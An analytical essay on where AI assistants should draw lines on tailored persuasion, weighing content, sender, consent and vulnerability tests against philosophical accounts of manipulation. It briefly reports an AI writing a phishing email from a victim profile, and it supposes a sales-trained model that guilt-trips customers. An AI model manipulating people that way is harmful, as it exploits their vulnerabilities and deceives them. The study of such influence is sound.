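# Where an AI assistant should draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate tailored persuasion

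## Tailored persuasion and the four proposed tests

Tailored persuasion, or persuasive personalization, means fitting a persuasive message to what the sender knows or infers about a particular person or group. An army recruiter does this by talking about college money to one school-leaver and comradeship to the next. Political campaigns, charities, advertisers and extremist groups do it too, as do ordinary people deciding how to raise something with a parent. All of them can now have the message written by an AI assistant, a chat program such as ChatGPT or Claude that runs on a language model (software that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of it). The companies behind these assistants therefore have to decide which of these requests the assistant should carry out. Their decision could depend on the message's content, the sender's identity, the recipient's consent or the recipient's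 vulnerability.

Health educators developed much of the vocabulary for tailored persuasion. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) lists three strategies. Personalization puts recognisable details of the reader into the text, such as a name or a recent event. Feedback tells readers something about themselves ("you have tried to quit twice this year"). Content matching picks the arguments most likely to move this particular reader. Content matching is the hardest for readers to notice, because an appeal to loyalty, unlike a name or medical history, doesn't reveal that it was chosen for them.

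Tailoring a message can require little change. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to write short political ads for climate action, each aimed at people who score high on one "moral foundation". Psychologists use that term for the kind of consideration a person relies on when deciding what is right. The loyalty version opens by asking whether the reader believes in "standing up for the people and places that you love", then turns to threatened coasts and duty to one's country. The fairness version opens with "a fair and just world for all", then turns to poor communities that cannot protect themselves. Both ads promote climate action, and neither depends on a false statement. The tailoring is in which considerations each ad presents and which it puts first.

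### From a broad audience to a single conversation

Persuaders can tailor a message to the whole public, to a group, to one named person, or reply by reply in a conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a behaviour specification, which is a company's published account of how its model should act, and it gives examples at most of these levels. A speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election is not aimed at any particular reader. A series of posts targets 18–25-year-olds in Great Britain, dwelling on their economic anxieties to stir anti-government feeling. A letter to a neighbour, John, plays on his insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

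Communication researchers use the term segmentation for dividing the public into groups. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* (2024) describes segmenting an audience by meaningful differences, either demographic (age, income, region) or psychographic (attitudes, values, habits). Writing for one of these groups is called targeting. Using data to send different messages to very small groups or to individuals is usually called microtargeting.

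The line between group and individual tailoring is blurry, because a message for one named person can still rely on generalizations about a group. According to *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (2024), definitions of tailoring typically involve decision rules that match information about one person with general characteristics of groups. An assistant does much the same when it learns that John values loyalty and then uses what tends to persuade people who value loyalty.

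In conversation, the persuader needs no file on the target beforehand, because the target keeps supplying new information. If someone raises an objection or mentions a sick mother, the next reply can respond to that. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines a hidden form of this, in which a language model adapts its persuasion to a person's physiological signals. These signals can change from minute to minute, and the person need not have said anything about them.

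### What senders fit a message to

The kind of information used matters as much as the level. Some of it concerns the target's beliefs and values. A message tailored to these argues from premises the person already holds, as the loyalty version of the climate ad does.

Other information concerns identity or personality, such as age, religion, occupation, or a trait like extraversion. Matz and colleagues also had an earlier OpenAI model write phone ads, using short prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Being extraverted is not a reason to buy a phone, so this kind of tailoring mostly changes the tone and imagery. For some identities it can also change the argument, since a parent, for example, has reasons to care about school funding that other people lack. Researchers often treat values and identity together. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding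 resistance* classes both as "motivational matching".

A message can also be tailored to the target's momentary state or weakness, such as grief, debt, loneliness, fear, or neighbour John's insecurities. It persuades because of the condition the person is in, and the same person might be unmoved by it at a better time.

A sender can use the same fact in more than one of these ways. Someone's job loss is relevant information when the sender offers them paid training, but the sender is pressing on a weakness when hinting that nobody else will have them now. Identifying the kind of tailoring therefore requires looking at how the message uses the fact, not just at what the sender knows.

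The sender can also be wrong about the target, which may make a tailored message less effective than a generic one. In the charity experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals that a language model had personalized for the wrong type of recipient did worse than generic ones. This gives senders a motive to learn more about people before writing to them.

### Sender, assistant and target

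Tailored persuasion here involves three parties. The sender is the person or organisation whose aims it serves. The assistant produces the words. The target is the person whose beliefs or actions the sender hopes to change.

In the drafting case, the assistant writes a message for a user to send to someone outside the conversation. In the speaking case, the assistant tries to persuade the person it is talking to. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reprints an example of each. In the drafting example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an AI-written profile of the intended victim to write a phishing email. In the speaking example, GPT-4 tried, on the researchers' instructions, to weaken a person's belief in a conspiracy theory about the 11 September 2001 attacks.

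A speaking case can still involve a sender, such as a shop that puts an AI sales agent on its website. Sometimes the target asks to be persuaded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two who is leaning towards Candidate X tells the assistant to change his view.

The two cases raise different moral questions. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, distinguishes people using these systems to manipulate others from influence that arises in the system's own output without human intention. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the behaviour specification for Claude, makes a similar distinction. Its standards of honesty and non-manipulation cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Anthropic treats whether Claude should help a user persuade, or even deceive, someone else as a question of avoiding harm. An assistant could therefore be honest and non-manipulative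 with its user and still, if the harm looked small enough, draft a message to a third party that it would never say on its own behalf.

In the drafting case, the assistant also gets all its information about the target from the user, who may be mistaken or lying. The target is not there to object, ask who is behind the message, or say "I never told them I lost my job". If the user claims that the target signed up for personalized messages, the assistant usually cannot check, because any consent was normally given elsewhere, such as by ticking a box on a website or in a chat at a recruiting stall. In the speaking case, the assistant can at least tell people that it is adapting to them and ask whether they mind.

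Even that advantage is uncertain, because the assistant cannot be sure that the person typing is the target. In its comment on the 41-year-old father, OpenAI points out that a user could get around a ban on targeted political messages by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The user could then forward the tailored argument to that person, which would make it a drafting case even though it looked like a speaking case with a willing target.

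### One request from four senders

Suppose an army recruiter, a political campaign, a charity and an extremist group each ask an assistant for a short, friendly message to a 19-year-old who has just lost a job, values loyalty and distrusts politicians. Each wants the message to get the 19-year-old to take a first step towards joining or supporting its organisation.

| Sender | What the message asks for | What it can do with loyalty | What it can do with distrust of politicians |
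|---|---|---|---|
| Army recruiter | A visit to the recruiting office, and later years of service | Promise comrades who look after each other | Present service as duty to the country, whoever governs it |
| Political campaign | A vote, or some evenings of knocking on doors | Appeal to standing by one's town | Present the candidate as an outsider |
| Charity | A monthly donation, or a weekly shift as a volunteer | Point to neighbours who need help | Stress that the help does not wait for politicians |
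| Extremist group | A private chat, then meetings, then membership | Demand loyalty to one's "own people" against an enemy | Say that politicians are traitors and voting is pointless |

In every row, the target is the same young, unemployed person, who is absent from the conversation. The assistant has the same three facts, and only the user's word for them. The writing task barely changes either. An opening like "You stick by people, and the people in charge didn't stick by you" would work for all four, although the campaign would have to use it carefully.

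The differences lie mostly outside the text. A 19-year-old can cancel a donation next month, but an enlistment contract is much harder to get out of. The charity is asking for money from someone who has just lost a wage. Two of the four paths, the army's and the extremist group's, may end with the target using violence, but only the army's recruit would do so under government orders and legal constraints. The senders also differ in who can hold them to account if the message misleads. Some differences do appear in the text, such as the enemy in the extremist version, but the group can leave that out of a first message and bring it up at the meeting.

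The example is simpler than real cases in that each sender admits who they are. An extremist recruiter who wanted help would more likely describe their organization as "a community group for young people".

### What a language model changes

These senders could all think of appealing to loyalty without a computer, but computers have made tailoring the appeal much less work. Matz and colleagues divide personalized persuasion into two steps: profiling the target's psychology and writing a message to suit it. Software had largely automated the profiling before chat assistants arrived, by estimating traits from people's Facebook Likes, posts and card spending. A person still had to write the messages, so it made sense to write one version for a large group and spend real effort only on the targets who seemed worth it. The models in that study date from early 2023 or before, and they needed only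 one sentence of instruction per message. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, and writing a thousand separate letters now takes little more work than writing one.

Bengio and colleagues note that distributing a message often costs more than producing it, and that studies disagree about how much personalization adds to its effect, so cheap writing does not necessarily make persuasion cheap. But an army or a campaign with a contact list has already paid for distribution, and a user trying to persuade one particular 19-year-old needs only a phone number.

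The other change is in who does the work. A human copywriter has a handful of clients, can meet them, and can turn one down without turning down the rest. The same assistant serves the recruiter, the campaign, the charity and the extremist group, often with only a few typed lines to tell them apart. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best single response to all of them, since its decisions work "more like policies than individual choices". On this view, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is slight or the benefit to everyone else is large. If the request about the 19-year-old left out the organisation's name, the thousand senders would presumably include youth workers,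 employers and football coaches as well as the four in the table, and the assistant would respond to all of them in the same way.

### The four tests

A policy on requests for tailored persuasion has to base its decisions on some feature of the request. The content test judges a request by what the message says and how the sender intends it to influence the target. It would check whether the message describes the job, cause or group truthfully, and whether the appeal to loyalty is manipulation, meaning influence by illegitimate means. Philosophers dispute which means are illegitimate.

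Under the sender test, the assistant judges a request by who is asking and for what cause. It could therefore write a message for the charity and refuse to write an identical one for the extremist group.

Under the consent test, tailored persuasion is legitimate if the target knows about the tailoring and has agreed to it. The 19-year-old may have ticked a box on a form at a recruiting stall, or may not know that a stranger has a note about the lost job.

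The vulnerability test is whether the request exploits a weakness or dependence of the target. The lost job, the target's age, and how the message uses them matter most here.

A policy can combine these tests. Anthropic lists both consent and the vulnerability of the people involved among the factors that should affect how much weight Claude gives a possible harm, along with the harm's severity and the number of people it would reach.

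## Philosophical accounts of manipulation, applied to tailored messages

The content test depends on knowing when a message is manipulative, but philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. They mostly agree that giving someone good reasons is normally fine and that threatening them is coercion. Some influence falls between the two without being manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of dressing up for a date, which is neither an argument nor a threat but would be odd to call manipulation. The entry also treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions.

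The definitions are easier to compare when the sender and target stay the same. In these three messages, the army recruiter addresses the 19-year-old who has lost a job and values loyalty, and we assume every sentence is true.

- The loyalty message: "You've always stuck by people who stuck by you. In a small unit, everyone has to. Come and meet some of them."
- The fear message: "Some people who lose a job at your age are still looking two years later." The recruiter knows that most of them find work within months, and leaves that out.
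- The late-night message: the wording is identical to the loyalty message. The recruiter heard about the dismissal that afternoon and sends it at eleven the same night, expecting a yes now and a no next week.

### Four definitions and an objection

According to Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the dominant view is that a manipulator always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. These are the abilities to check beliefs for consistency, weigh options against one's values, take in new information and act on the result. Clear cases of bypassing are mostly imaginary, such as a villain who controls someone's brain with a gadget. Subverting is more familiar. In one of Gorin's cases, officials who want more power use a compliant media to frighten the public, then present their bill as a security measure. The bill passes because frightened people give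 safety too much weight.

A manipulator can also use a weakness that the target already has. Gorin imagines a doctor who thinks a treatment would be wasted on a 90-year-old patient. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive it. She would have wanted the treatment if she had heard that 90 percent survive, so the doctor is using a bias she already had. To cover this case, defenders of the view need a wider definition that includes any process that prevents the target from reasoning properly. The late-night message is then probably manipulative, because the recruiter is using distress that someone else caused. The loyalty message is not, because it invites an inference that the target can think through and reject.

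In a 1996 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless jealousy. The fear message also fits this definition because, although its one sentence is true, the recruiter wants the target to feel more fear than the full figures would support.

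Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation requires causing a false belief or misplaced emotion. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may wear a parent down without causing either. Noggle widened the account in 2020, defining manipulation as inducing a mistake. In a 2025 statement of that account, giving in against one's own better judgement counts as a mistake. In the case of the recruiter's late-night message, it is hard to say which of the target's emotions is faulty, since someone who lost a job that afternoon has every reason to be upset. On the newer version, the recruiter is manipulating if the plan relies on the target agreeing against their own better judgement. Joel Rudinow reached a similar verdict more directly in 1978, defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

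Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It typically exploits weaknesses in how they make decisions, as in framing effects and gaslighting. The definition seems to fit tailored messages well, because readers rarely notice that the content has been matched to them. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that it doesn't specify what has to be hidden. It could be the sender's goal, the psychological mechanism, or how someone produced the message. If it is the last, any AI-written text that doesn't disclose its origin, presumably even a thank-you note, would be manipulative.

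The 19-year-old can see the appeal to loyalty in the message and can guess that the army wants recruits, but can't see that the recruiter chose loyalty based on a profile and would have written about college money to somebody else. If the selection has to be visible, the loyalty message is manipulative until the recruiter discloses the selection.

Some clear cases of manipulation are not hidden. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and websites that make cancelling a subscription exhausting. The victims often know exactly what is happening. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stops being manipulation once people see it, the burden shifts to victims to get better at spotting it.

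Klenk proposes instead that a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it will work, not because it will show the target reasons. Examples include a fraudster who texts a parent while posing as their child in distress, and a campaign that picks pictures of foreign-looking people because they stir up xenophobia. The fear message counts as manipulative because a recruiter who wanted to give the target an accurate picture would have included the usual outcome. So does the late-night message, because the reasons for enlisting will be just as good next week, when the target can judge them better. Whether the loyalty message is manipulative depends on why the recruiter chose it. It isn't if the recruiter chose it to show this person what they believe is a real reason to enlist, namely comradeship, but an identical message chosen only for its response rate is.

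This definition may cover too much, including dressing up for a job interview, which Klenk cites as an influence that doesn't look manipulative. The applicant picks a suit because suits work, even though a suit reveals little about how well they would do the job.

Gorin's main objection to the dominant view is that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons. Someone who cares only about what works will use sound arguments whenever they work best. Gorin imagines a person who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and until then earns the victim's trust with sensible advice and true statements. The liar then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin also imagines a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming, adopts whichever other positions poll best, argues for them persuasively and wins. Those positions, Gorin adds, might even be correct.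 In both cases the audience reasons well from good reasons, but Gorin still thinks the speaker has manipulated them. Not everyone will share that intuition about the liar, who could be described as preparing to manipulate someone without ever doing it, but the candidate's case is harder to explain away.

| Account | Loyalty message | Fear message | Late-night message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No | Yes, if the fear or the omission distorts the target's judgement | Yes, if distress has weakened the target's judgement |
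| Noggle: faulty mental states | No | Yes | Unclear on the 1996 version; yes on the later version if the target gives in against their better judgement |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence | Only if the selection of the appeal has to be visible | Probably, unless the target could easily find the missing figures | Yes, unless the recruiter is open about the timing |
| Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Depends on why the recruiter chose loyalty | Yes | Yes |
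| Gorin: good reasons can be tools of manipulation | Possibly | Yes | Probably |

The fear message counts as manipulative or likely manipulative in every row, but it contains no false sentences, so an assistant that checked only for falsehoods would write it.

The loyalty and late-night messages have identical wording, so any difference in how we judge them must come from the timing or the recruiter's motive. Invented cases can show that a feature matters morally by holding everything else fixed, but they can't show how often real recruiters time their messages this way, or whether an assistant could tell when one was doing it.

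Influencing someone in distress is not always wrong. Gorin describes a doctor who uses a framing effect to get a severely depressed patient to choose what she, on reflection, thinks is right. Gorin counts this as manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because the patient's illness has made her less responsive to reasons and because she has good reason, from her own point of view, to make that choice. Much the same reasons could justify a crisis line contacting someone on the worst night of their life. The recruiter could perhaps claim the first reason but hardly the second, since they chose tonight because the target would refuse next week.

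Other philosophers would say that even helpful manipulation has something wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation seems justified on balance, but another way would still have been better.

### Arguing from beliefs the sender does not share

The loyalty message becomes harder to judge if the recruiter thinks loyalty is nonsense. Gorin also describes a case like this, in which Jones, a presidential candidate, regularly quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives while being very sceptical that God exists. The voters reason well and conclude, as Jones wanted, that Jones is like them.

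In September 2015, while running for president, Bernie Sanders told about 12,000 people at Liberty University, a conservative evangelical institution, that Christians should find vast inequality intolerable, and he cited the prophet Amos on justice. Sanders, a secular Jew, also told them that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible. Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, presents the speech as an example of arguing sincerely from other people's premises.

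The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of public reason as requiring that the rules of common life be justifiable or acceptable to everyone they claim authority over. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls wants public justifications to address people simply as citizens, setting aside their class, income and religious or philosophical doctrine, which is close to the opposite of tailoring. But he also allows what he calls reasoning from conjecture, in which a citizen starts from someone else's doctrine and tries to show that, despite what they might think, it is compatible with a reasonable political view. Rawls insists that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative", and that speakers explain their intentions openly and say that they do not assert the premises themselves.

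An atheist can meet that condition without pretence, because the atheist asserts only that anyone who believes the premise has reason to accept the conclusion. Jones, however, lets the audience think he believes the premise.

Wong was replying to Clayton and Stevens, who think politicians should leave religious arguments to people who share the faith. Clayton and Stevens accept that an outsider can be sincere, but doubt that the listeners will believe it. Someone explaining another person's religion to them can easily seem biased, arrogant or unqualified. Announcing "I don't believe any of this, but you should" may make things worse. They note that some Christian apologists refuse to debate doctrine with non-Christians at all. Schwartzman had already defended conjecture in 2012 against worries about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the speaker's authority. Wong concedes that speakers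 can weaken their argument by admitting they are outsiders, but thinks they should admit it anyway.

Clayton and Stevens treat which approach works better as an empirical question. On the moral question, they largely agree with Wong that a speaker who deliberately conceals their beliefs or intentions is arguing in bad faith. Their practical worry still matters for tailored persuasion. If being honest about one's own beliefs makes a message less persuasive, senders have a motive to leave those beliefs out, and an AI assistant can write fluently as a believer for anyone who asks.

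A stricter rule would allow persuaders to appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. The political theorist Keith Dowding includes both requirements in an ideal of democratic persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This seems too strict for everyday messages. Suppose an atheist writes to his Christian uncle about taking in a refugee family and mentions the Good Samaritan as a parable the uncle lives by. The uncle knows his nephew is an atheist, and the parable bears on what the uncle has reason to do given his own beliefs. It would hardly be more respectful for the nephew to argue only from premises his uncle rejects.

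Rawls was writing about citizens who disagree over basic political questions, so his condition doesn't apply neatly to recruiting or fundraising. Wong also wants the speaker to be open to changing their mind, and few army recruiters are open to becoming pacifists. But the ban on pretending still applies. The nephew's letter meets it without any special disclaimer, while a campaign violates it by writing to 40,000 churchgoers as "a fellow believer" on behalf of a candidate who isn't one.

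Being open about a message's premises does not make it legitimate if the sender hides its purpose. Gorin describes James, who stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques. Jacques thinks life would not be worth living if there were no God. James presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Even if James had been completely frank about his own views on religion, the conversation would have been wrong for the same reason.

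### Can an appeal to emotion be fair?

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025), which deals with software designs that deceive or manipulate users, objects to any test based on rationality. Its objection is that if most people decide by intuition, desire and feeling anyway, interference with their reasoning is a poor criterion for wrongful influence. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture manipulation. The book also treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with no sharp line at any point. On this account, an influence is more manipulative the more it exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency or has effects the target doesn't want.

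One reply is that emotions can be accurate. Being afraid of a serious danger is part of understanding it. Graphic pictures of what smoking does aren't obviously manipulative, even though they may tell smokers nothing new, because the diseases are as bad as they look. On Noggle's standard, one should ask whether the emotion suits the facts and whether what provokes it is relevant to the choice. The fear message fails this test, but a small change would help: "Some people your age are still looking after two years, though most find something within months. If you'd like a steady wage sooner, come and talk to us." This version still appeals to a worry about money, but the worry is now roughly in proportion to the risk. It is probably also less effective.

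This reply requires someone to decide how much fear a situation deserves. Statistics help with that decision when the subject is youth unemployment, but much less when it is immigration or abortion, where people who accept the same figures can still disagree about how alarmed to be. An assistant that judged whether emotions were accurate would therefore sometimes take sides in politics.

A related objection is that nobody can present a choice without tilting it. A doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a recruiter has to choose which point to open with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door on the way to the interview.

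A policy may not need a full definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, also discussed in the entry, suggests identifying the specific feature that makes people call something manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. An assistant could then check whether a message omits a fact that would change the target's mind, or whether the sender is only pretending to hold a belief.

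### Manipulation without a manipulator

Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as an attempt, which requires intent, and a language model may not intend anything. This is less of a problem when the assistant drafts a message for a user, because a user who asks for a phishing email intends to trick the recipient whether or not the assistant intends anything.

But sometimes no human intends the manipulation either. Klenk gives the example of a website owner who lets software test several designs and adopt the one that sells the most. If that design is deceptive, the owner has misled customers without meaning to, perhaps without ever looking at it. Similarly, a company that trained a customer-service model to maximise sales could end up with one that guilt-trips people.

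Klenk judges manipulation by function instead of intention. The function of the "watch next video" prompt on a video site may be to keep people watching. If revealing reasons is not part of that function, the prompt is manipulative whatever its designers intended. For generated text, Klenk suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that particular user. A difference could be a sign of manipulation.

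Applied to the fear message, this would mean asking for a version that aims only to inform, which would probably include the missing statistic. Klenk acknowledges that "revealing reasons" first needs a clearer definition, and that the account may classify too much as manipulation. If a model produces sentences because they are likely, regardless of whether they are true, then everything it writes might count as manipulative, and the definition couldn't distinguish good requests from bad ones.

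In a 2021 paper on language agents, Kenton and colleagues used a broader definition of manipulation that included bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. They argued that covering more is safer, but admitted that their definition might be too wide. Klenk also considers a practical argument for leaving out intention, that regulators and designers need a definition that applies to the systems they actually deal with. That seems a fair reason to write a rule this way, even if it doesn't settle what manipulation is. In the later chapter, Klenk adds that a system with a good goal, such as encouraging healthier habits, can still pursue it by manipulative means, for instance by bypassing the user's reasoning or consent.

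Manipulation still can't be identified from the words alone. As Klenk points out, "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and a program that classified texts would need to know a good deal about the context to tell which. In the drafting case, the assistant sees the user's request, which the target does not. A request such as "make it something she'll say yes to tonight, while she's still upset" reveals the motive, but if a user with the same plan asks only for a friendly note about comradeship, the assistant can't distinguish that user from an honest one.

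## Arguments for and against judging by content, sender, consent or vulnerability

An assistant usually can't tell why a user chose a particular appeal, so a policy has to rely on what the user types and what the assistant can reasonably infer from it. The policy could judge a request by what the message says, who sends it, what the target agreed to, or what situation the target is in. A good way to examine each test is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. If they seem morally different, the feature matters, though an assistant may still be unable to decide requests by it alone.

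### What the message says

A content test is the easiest of the four to apply. The assistant has the message, or is about to write it, and doesn't need to trust what users say about themselves. It can also treat all senders alike, refusing to invent statistics for a charity as well as for an extremist group, and people with opposite politics can accept the same rule.

*The TARES Test* (Baker and Martinson, 2001) describes the case of Profile bread. Its maker's ads implied that people could lose weight by eating it because it had fewer calories than other breads. It had the same number of calories per ounce, but the bakery cut the slices thinner. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to correct the false impression. An ad from the same bakery to the same dieter could have read "fewer calories per slice, because we slice it thinner". Only this version would let the dieter see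 that a thinner slice of any bread would do as well.

The bread ads also show why a content test has to cover more than false sentences. Baker and Martinson require a message to be truthful as well as true, meaning that the persuader intends to give people the information they need to decide well. The recruiter's fear message fails that standard because it left out that most young people find work within months. The late-night message has the same wording as the loyalty message, so it would pass unless the user revealed the plan.

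Sometimes no single message is at fault. In *Microtargeting people as a mere means*, Jongepier and Wieland (2022) illustrate the "chameleon effect" with a politician who holds profiles of many voters. Alice, who seems to dislike immigrants, gets an ad promising to curtail immigration. Bob, who seems progressive, gets one promising to fight discrimination against immigrants in the job market. Unemployed people read that monthly welfare payments will rise, and people who care mainly about tax read that nobody will receive welfare for more than a year.

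A government could do all four of these things. But each voter gets a false idea of what the politician will put first, or will still care about once coalition talks begin. Other sets of messages come closer to contradicting each other. Jongepier and Wieland discuss a Dutch experiment with political ads in which a fearful version warned that the country's safety was at stake, while a cheerful version said the country was safer than ever. An assistant asked to write only one of them might see it as ordinary campaign rhetoric.

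The assistant could fix this by applying the content test to the whole set. If a campaign asks for all the versions together, the assistant can check whether they fit together and whether the politician would mind Alice reading Bob's. This resembles the philosopher Sissela Bok's test of publicity, which Baker and Martinson adopt and which requires persuaders to be willing to defend their actions to an audience of representative people. But a campaign can avoid the check by asking for each version in a separate conversation. Only someone who can see the ads side by side, such as a journalist with access to a public archive, could then notice the problem.

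### Who is asking, and for what

*Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander), an early attempt to write ethical rules for persuasive software, describes three people who try to persuade a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. The first wants the stranger to be healthier, the second needs to raise money for the family farm, and the third secretly hopes the stranger will eat a bad piece of fruit and fall ill. All three could use the same words, so an assistant that judged only content would help the person who wants the stranger to fall ill.

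Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, argue more generally for looking at purposes. Things other than reasons sway people all the time. One person's yawn makes others yawn, and crossed arms can put people off without anyone intending it. If non-rational influence were enough for manipulation, almost everything would count. They therefore think that manipulation requires someone who deliberately steers another person towards the manipulator's own ends, and that this is much of what makes it worrying.

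Judging by sender is difficult in practice because anyone can type "I work for a charity". An assistant can usually take it seriously when a user admits to recruiting for a violent group, since few people other than novelists and researchers would say so falsely. A claim that makes the request look better deserves less weight, because people with something to hide will make it too. A sender test therefore mostly catches users who are candid or careless.

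Another objection is that the company would have the power to favour one lawful cause over another. It would do this if it let its assistant write tailored letters for army recruiters but not for peace campaigners who try to talk 19-year-olds out of enlisting, or the other way round. Refusing both isn't perfectly neutral either, since the army can afford human copywriters and the peace campaigners may not be able to.

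Part of the problem goes away if the company separates the sender's aim, legal standing and accountability. The aim is what the sender wants to happen. Legal standing is whether the law allows the sender to operate and to ask for this. Accountability is whether anyone, such as a court, a regulator or an electorate, can make the sender answer for a misleading message. A sender often does well on one of these and badly on another. A pensioner collecting for a neighbour's operation may have an excellent aim but be accountable to nobody beyond the neighbours. A licensed lender has legal standing and a regulator, but may not care whether borrowers end up better off. An opposition party that a dictatorship has banned has no legal standing, but many people would think better of it because of the ban.

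A company can refuse to help when a sender clearly aims to hurt someone, without deciding which lawful cause is best. It can also be more careful with senders who are accountable to nobody. If a recruiter promises training that doesn't exist, the recruit at least has somewhere to complain, unlike someone who joins a secret group on a false promise. A sender's legal standing is useful mainly as a rough guide, and it is a poor one in countries where the law is unjust.

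Violent extremism is a special case because the objection to helping has little to do with tailoring. A generic, entirely honest leaflet recruiting people to plant bombs would be as bad as a tailored one. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's first principle is that a persuasive technology should never aim at an outcome that would be unethical if it happened without persuasion, or if someone used persuasion without the technology to bring it about. In their example, Brian convinces Fannie to murder Jeff, and both are responsible for the murder. The harm to Jeff is the same even if Brian argued respectfully or Fannie agreed to hear tailored arguments.

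Armies recruit people for violence too. The usual reply is that soldiers use force under law and public command, whereas a terrorist cell answers to nobody outside it. A pacifist will not accept this, and some armies have worse records than the rebels they fight. So the case for an exception is strongest for groups that plan attacks on civilians. It is much weaker if the company extends "extremism" to peaceful people with extreme opinions, because the company is then choosing between lawful causes again.

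### What the target has agreed to

Two smokers fill in a clinic's questionnaire and later receive the same letter from it, urging them to quit for their daughters' sake. The clinic told one that it would use her answers to choose the arguments most likely to persuade her, and she agreed. It told the other that the answers were for a survey. Even if the letter helps both women quit, the one who thought she was answering a survey has a complaint that the other lacks.

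The argument for a consent test is that it leaves the decision to the person being persuaded, so neither the sender nor the company has to judge what is good for that person. Jongepier and Wieland describe caring about consent as, at its core, respecting another person's capacity to make their own choices.

Consent is valid only if the person is capable of understanding the decision and knows the facts that matter to it. They have to choose freely, without deceit or undue pressure, and agree to the specific thing that the other party then does. They should also be able to change their mind later. Much online consent fails these conditions. People click "accept" because the pop-up is in the way and the privacy policy would take too long to read. Jongepier and Wieland call such consent spurious.

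The requirement of specificity is especially important here, because a target might agree to any of these things without agreeing to the others:

- receiving messages from the sender
- the sender's use of certain data
- persuasion by means chosen to suit the target's psychology

If the 19-year-old ticked a box at a recruiting stall, the army has permission to text them. The box may also have covered storing their phone number and date of birth, but it almost certainly did not cover a note from a friend of the recruiter about the lost job. Someone can also let an organisation use "the information I provide" without imagining that it will infer that they value loyalty and tailor its messages to that.

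*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for robots between customisation, where users set the options themselves, and adaptation, where the robot changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings or the interaction. Someone who ticks "engineering jobs" on a form knows roughly what they will get, but someone whose loneliness a program infers from when they reply has made no choice about it. A notice doesn't necessarily solve this problem. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which examines how personalization affects decisions people make with AI help, a generic notice that a response is personalized is not specific enough.

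Specific notice has its own difficulty, because some methods may stop working once the target notices them. Jongepier and Wieland imagine a political ad preceded by a warning that the party chose it to suit the viewer's personality. They think the warning would probably spoil the ad, and they find it odd to ask people whether they want to be manipulated.

People can agree in advance to some surprises. Those who buy tickets to a magic show agree to be fooled without knowing how, and a patient in a placebo trial agrees not to know which pill she is taking. A smoker could likewise tell her clinic, "Use whatever gets to me, and don't tell me when you're doing it." She has chosen the goal, understands the general kind of method, and can call it off. The 19-year-old has not chosen enlistment as a goal. If they would reject the message on learning why it is about loyalty, the box they ticked last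 month is poor evidence that they accept being persuaded that way.

Labelling a message also doesn't ensure that people notice how it is meant to influence them. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), labels modelled on ordinary e-commerce disclosures did not seem to be enough for customers to recognise the AI's persuasion. A sender could therefore disclose the tailoring, lose little of its effect, and still not have informed consent.

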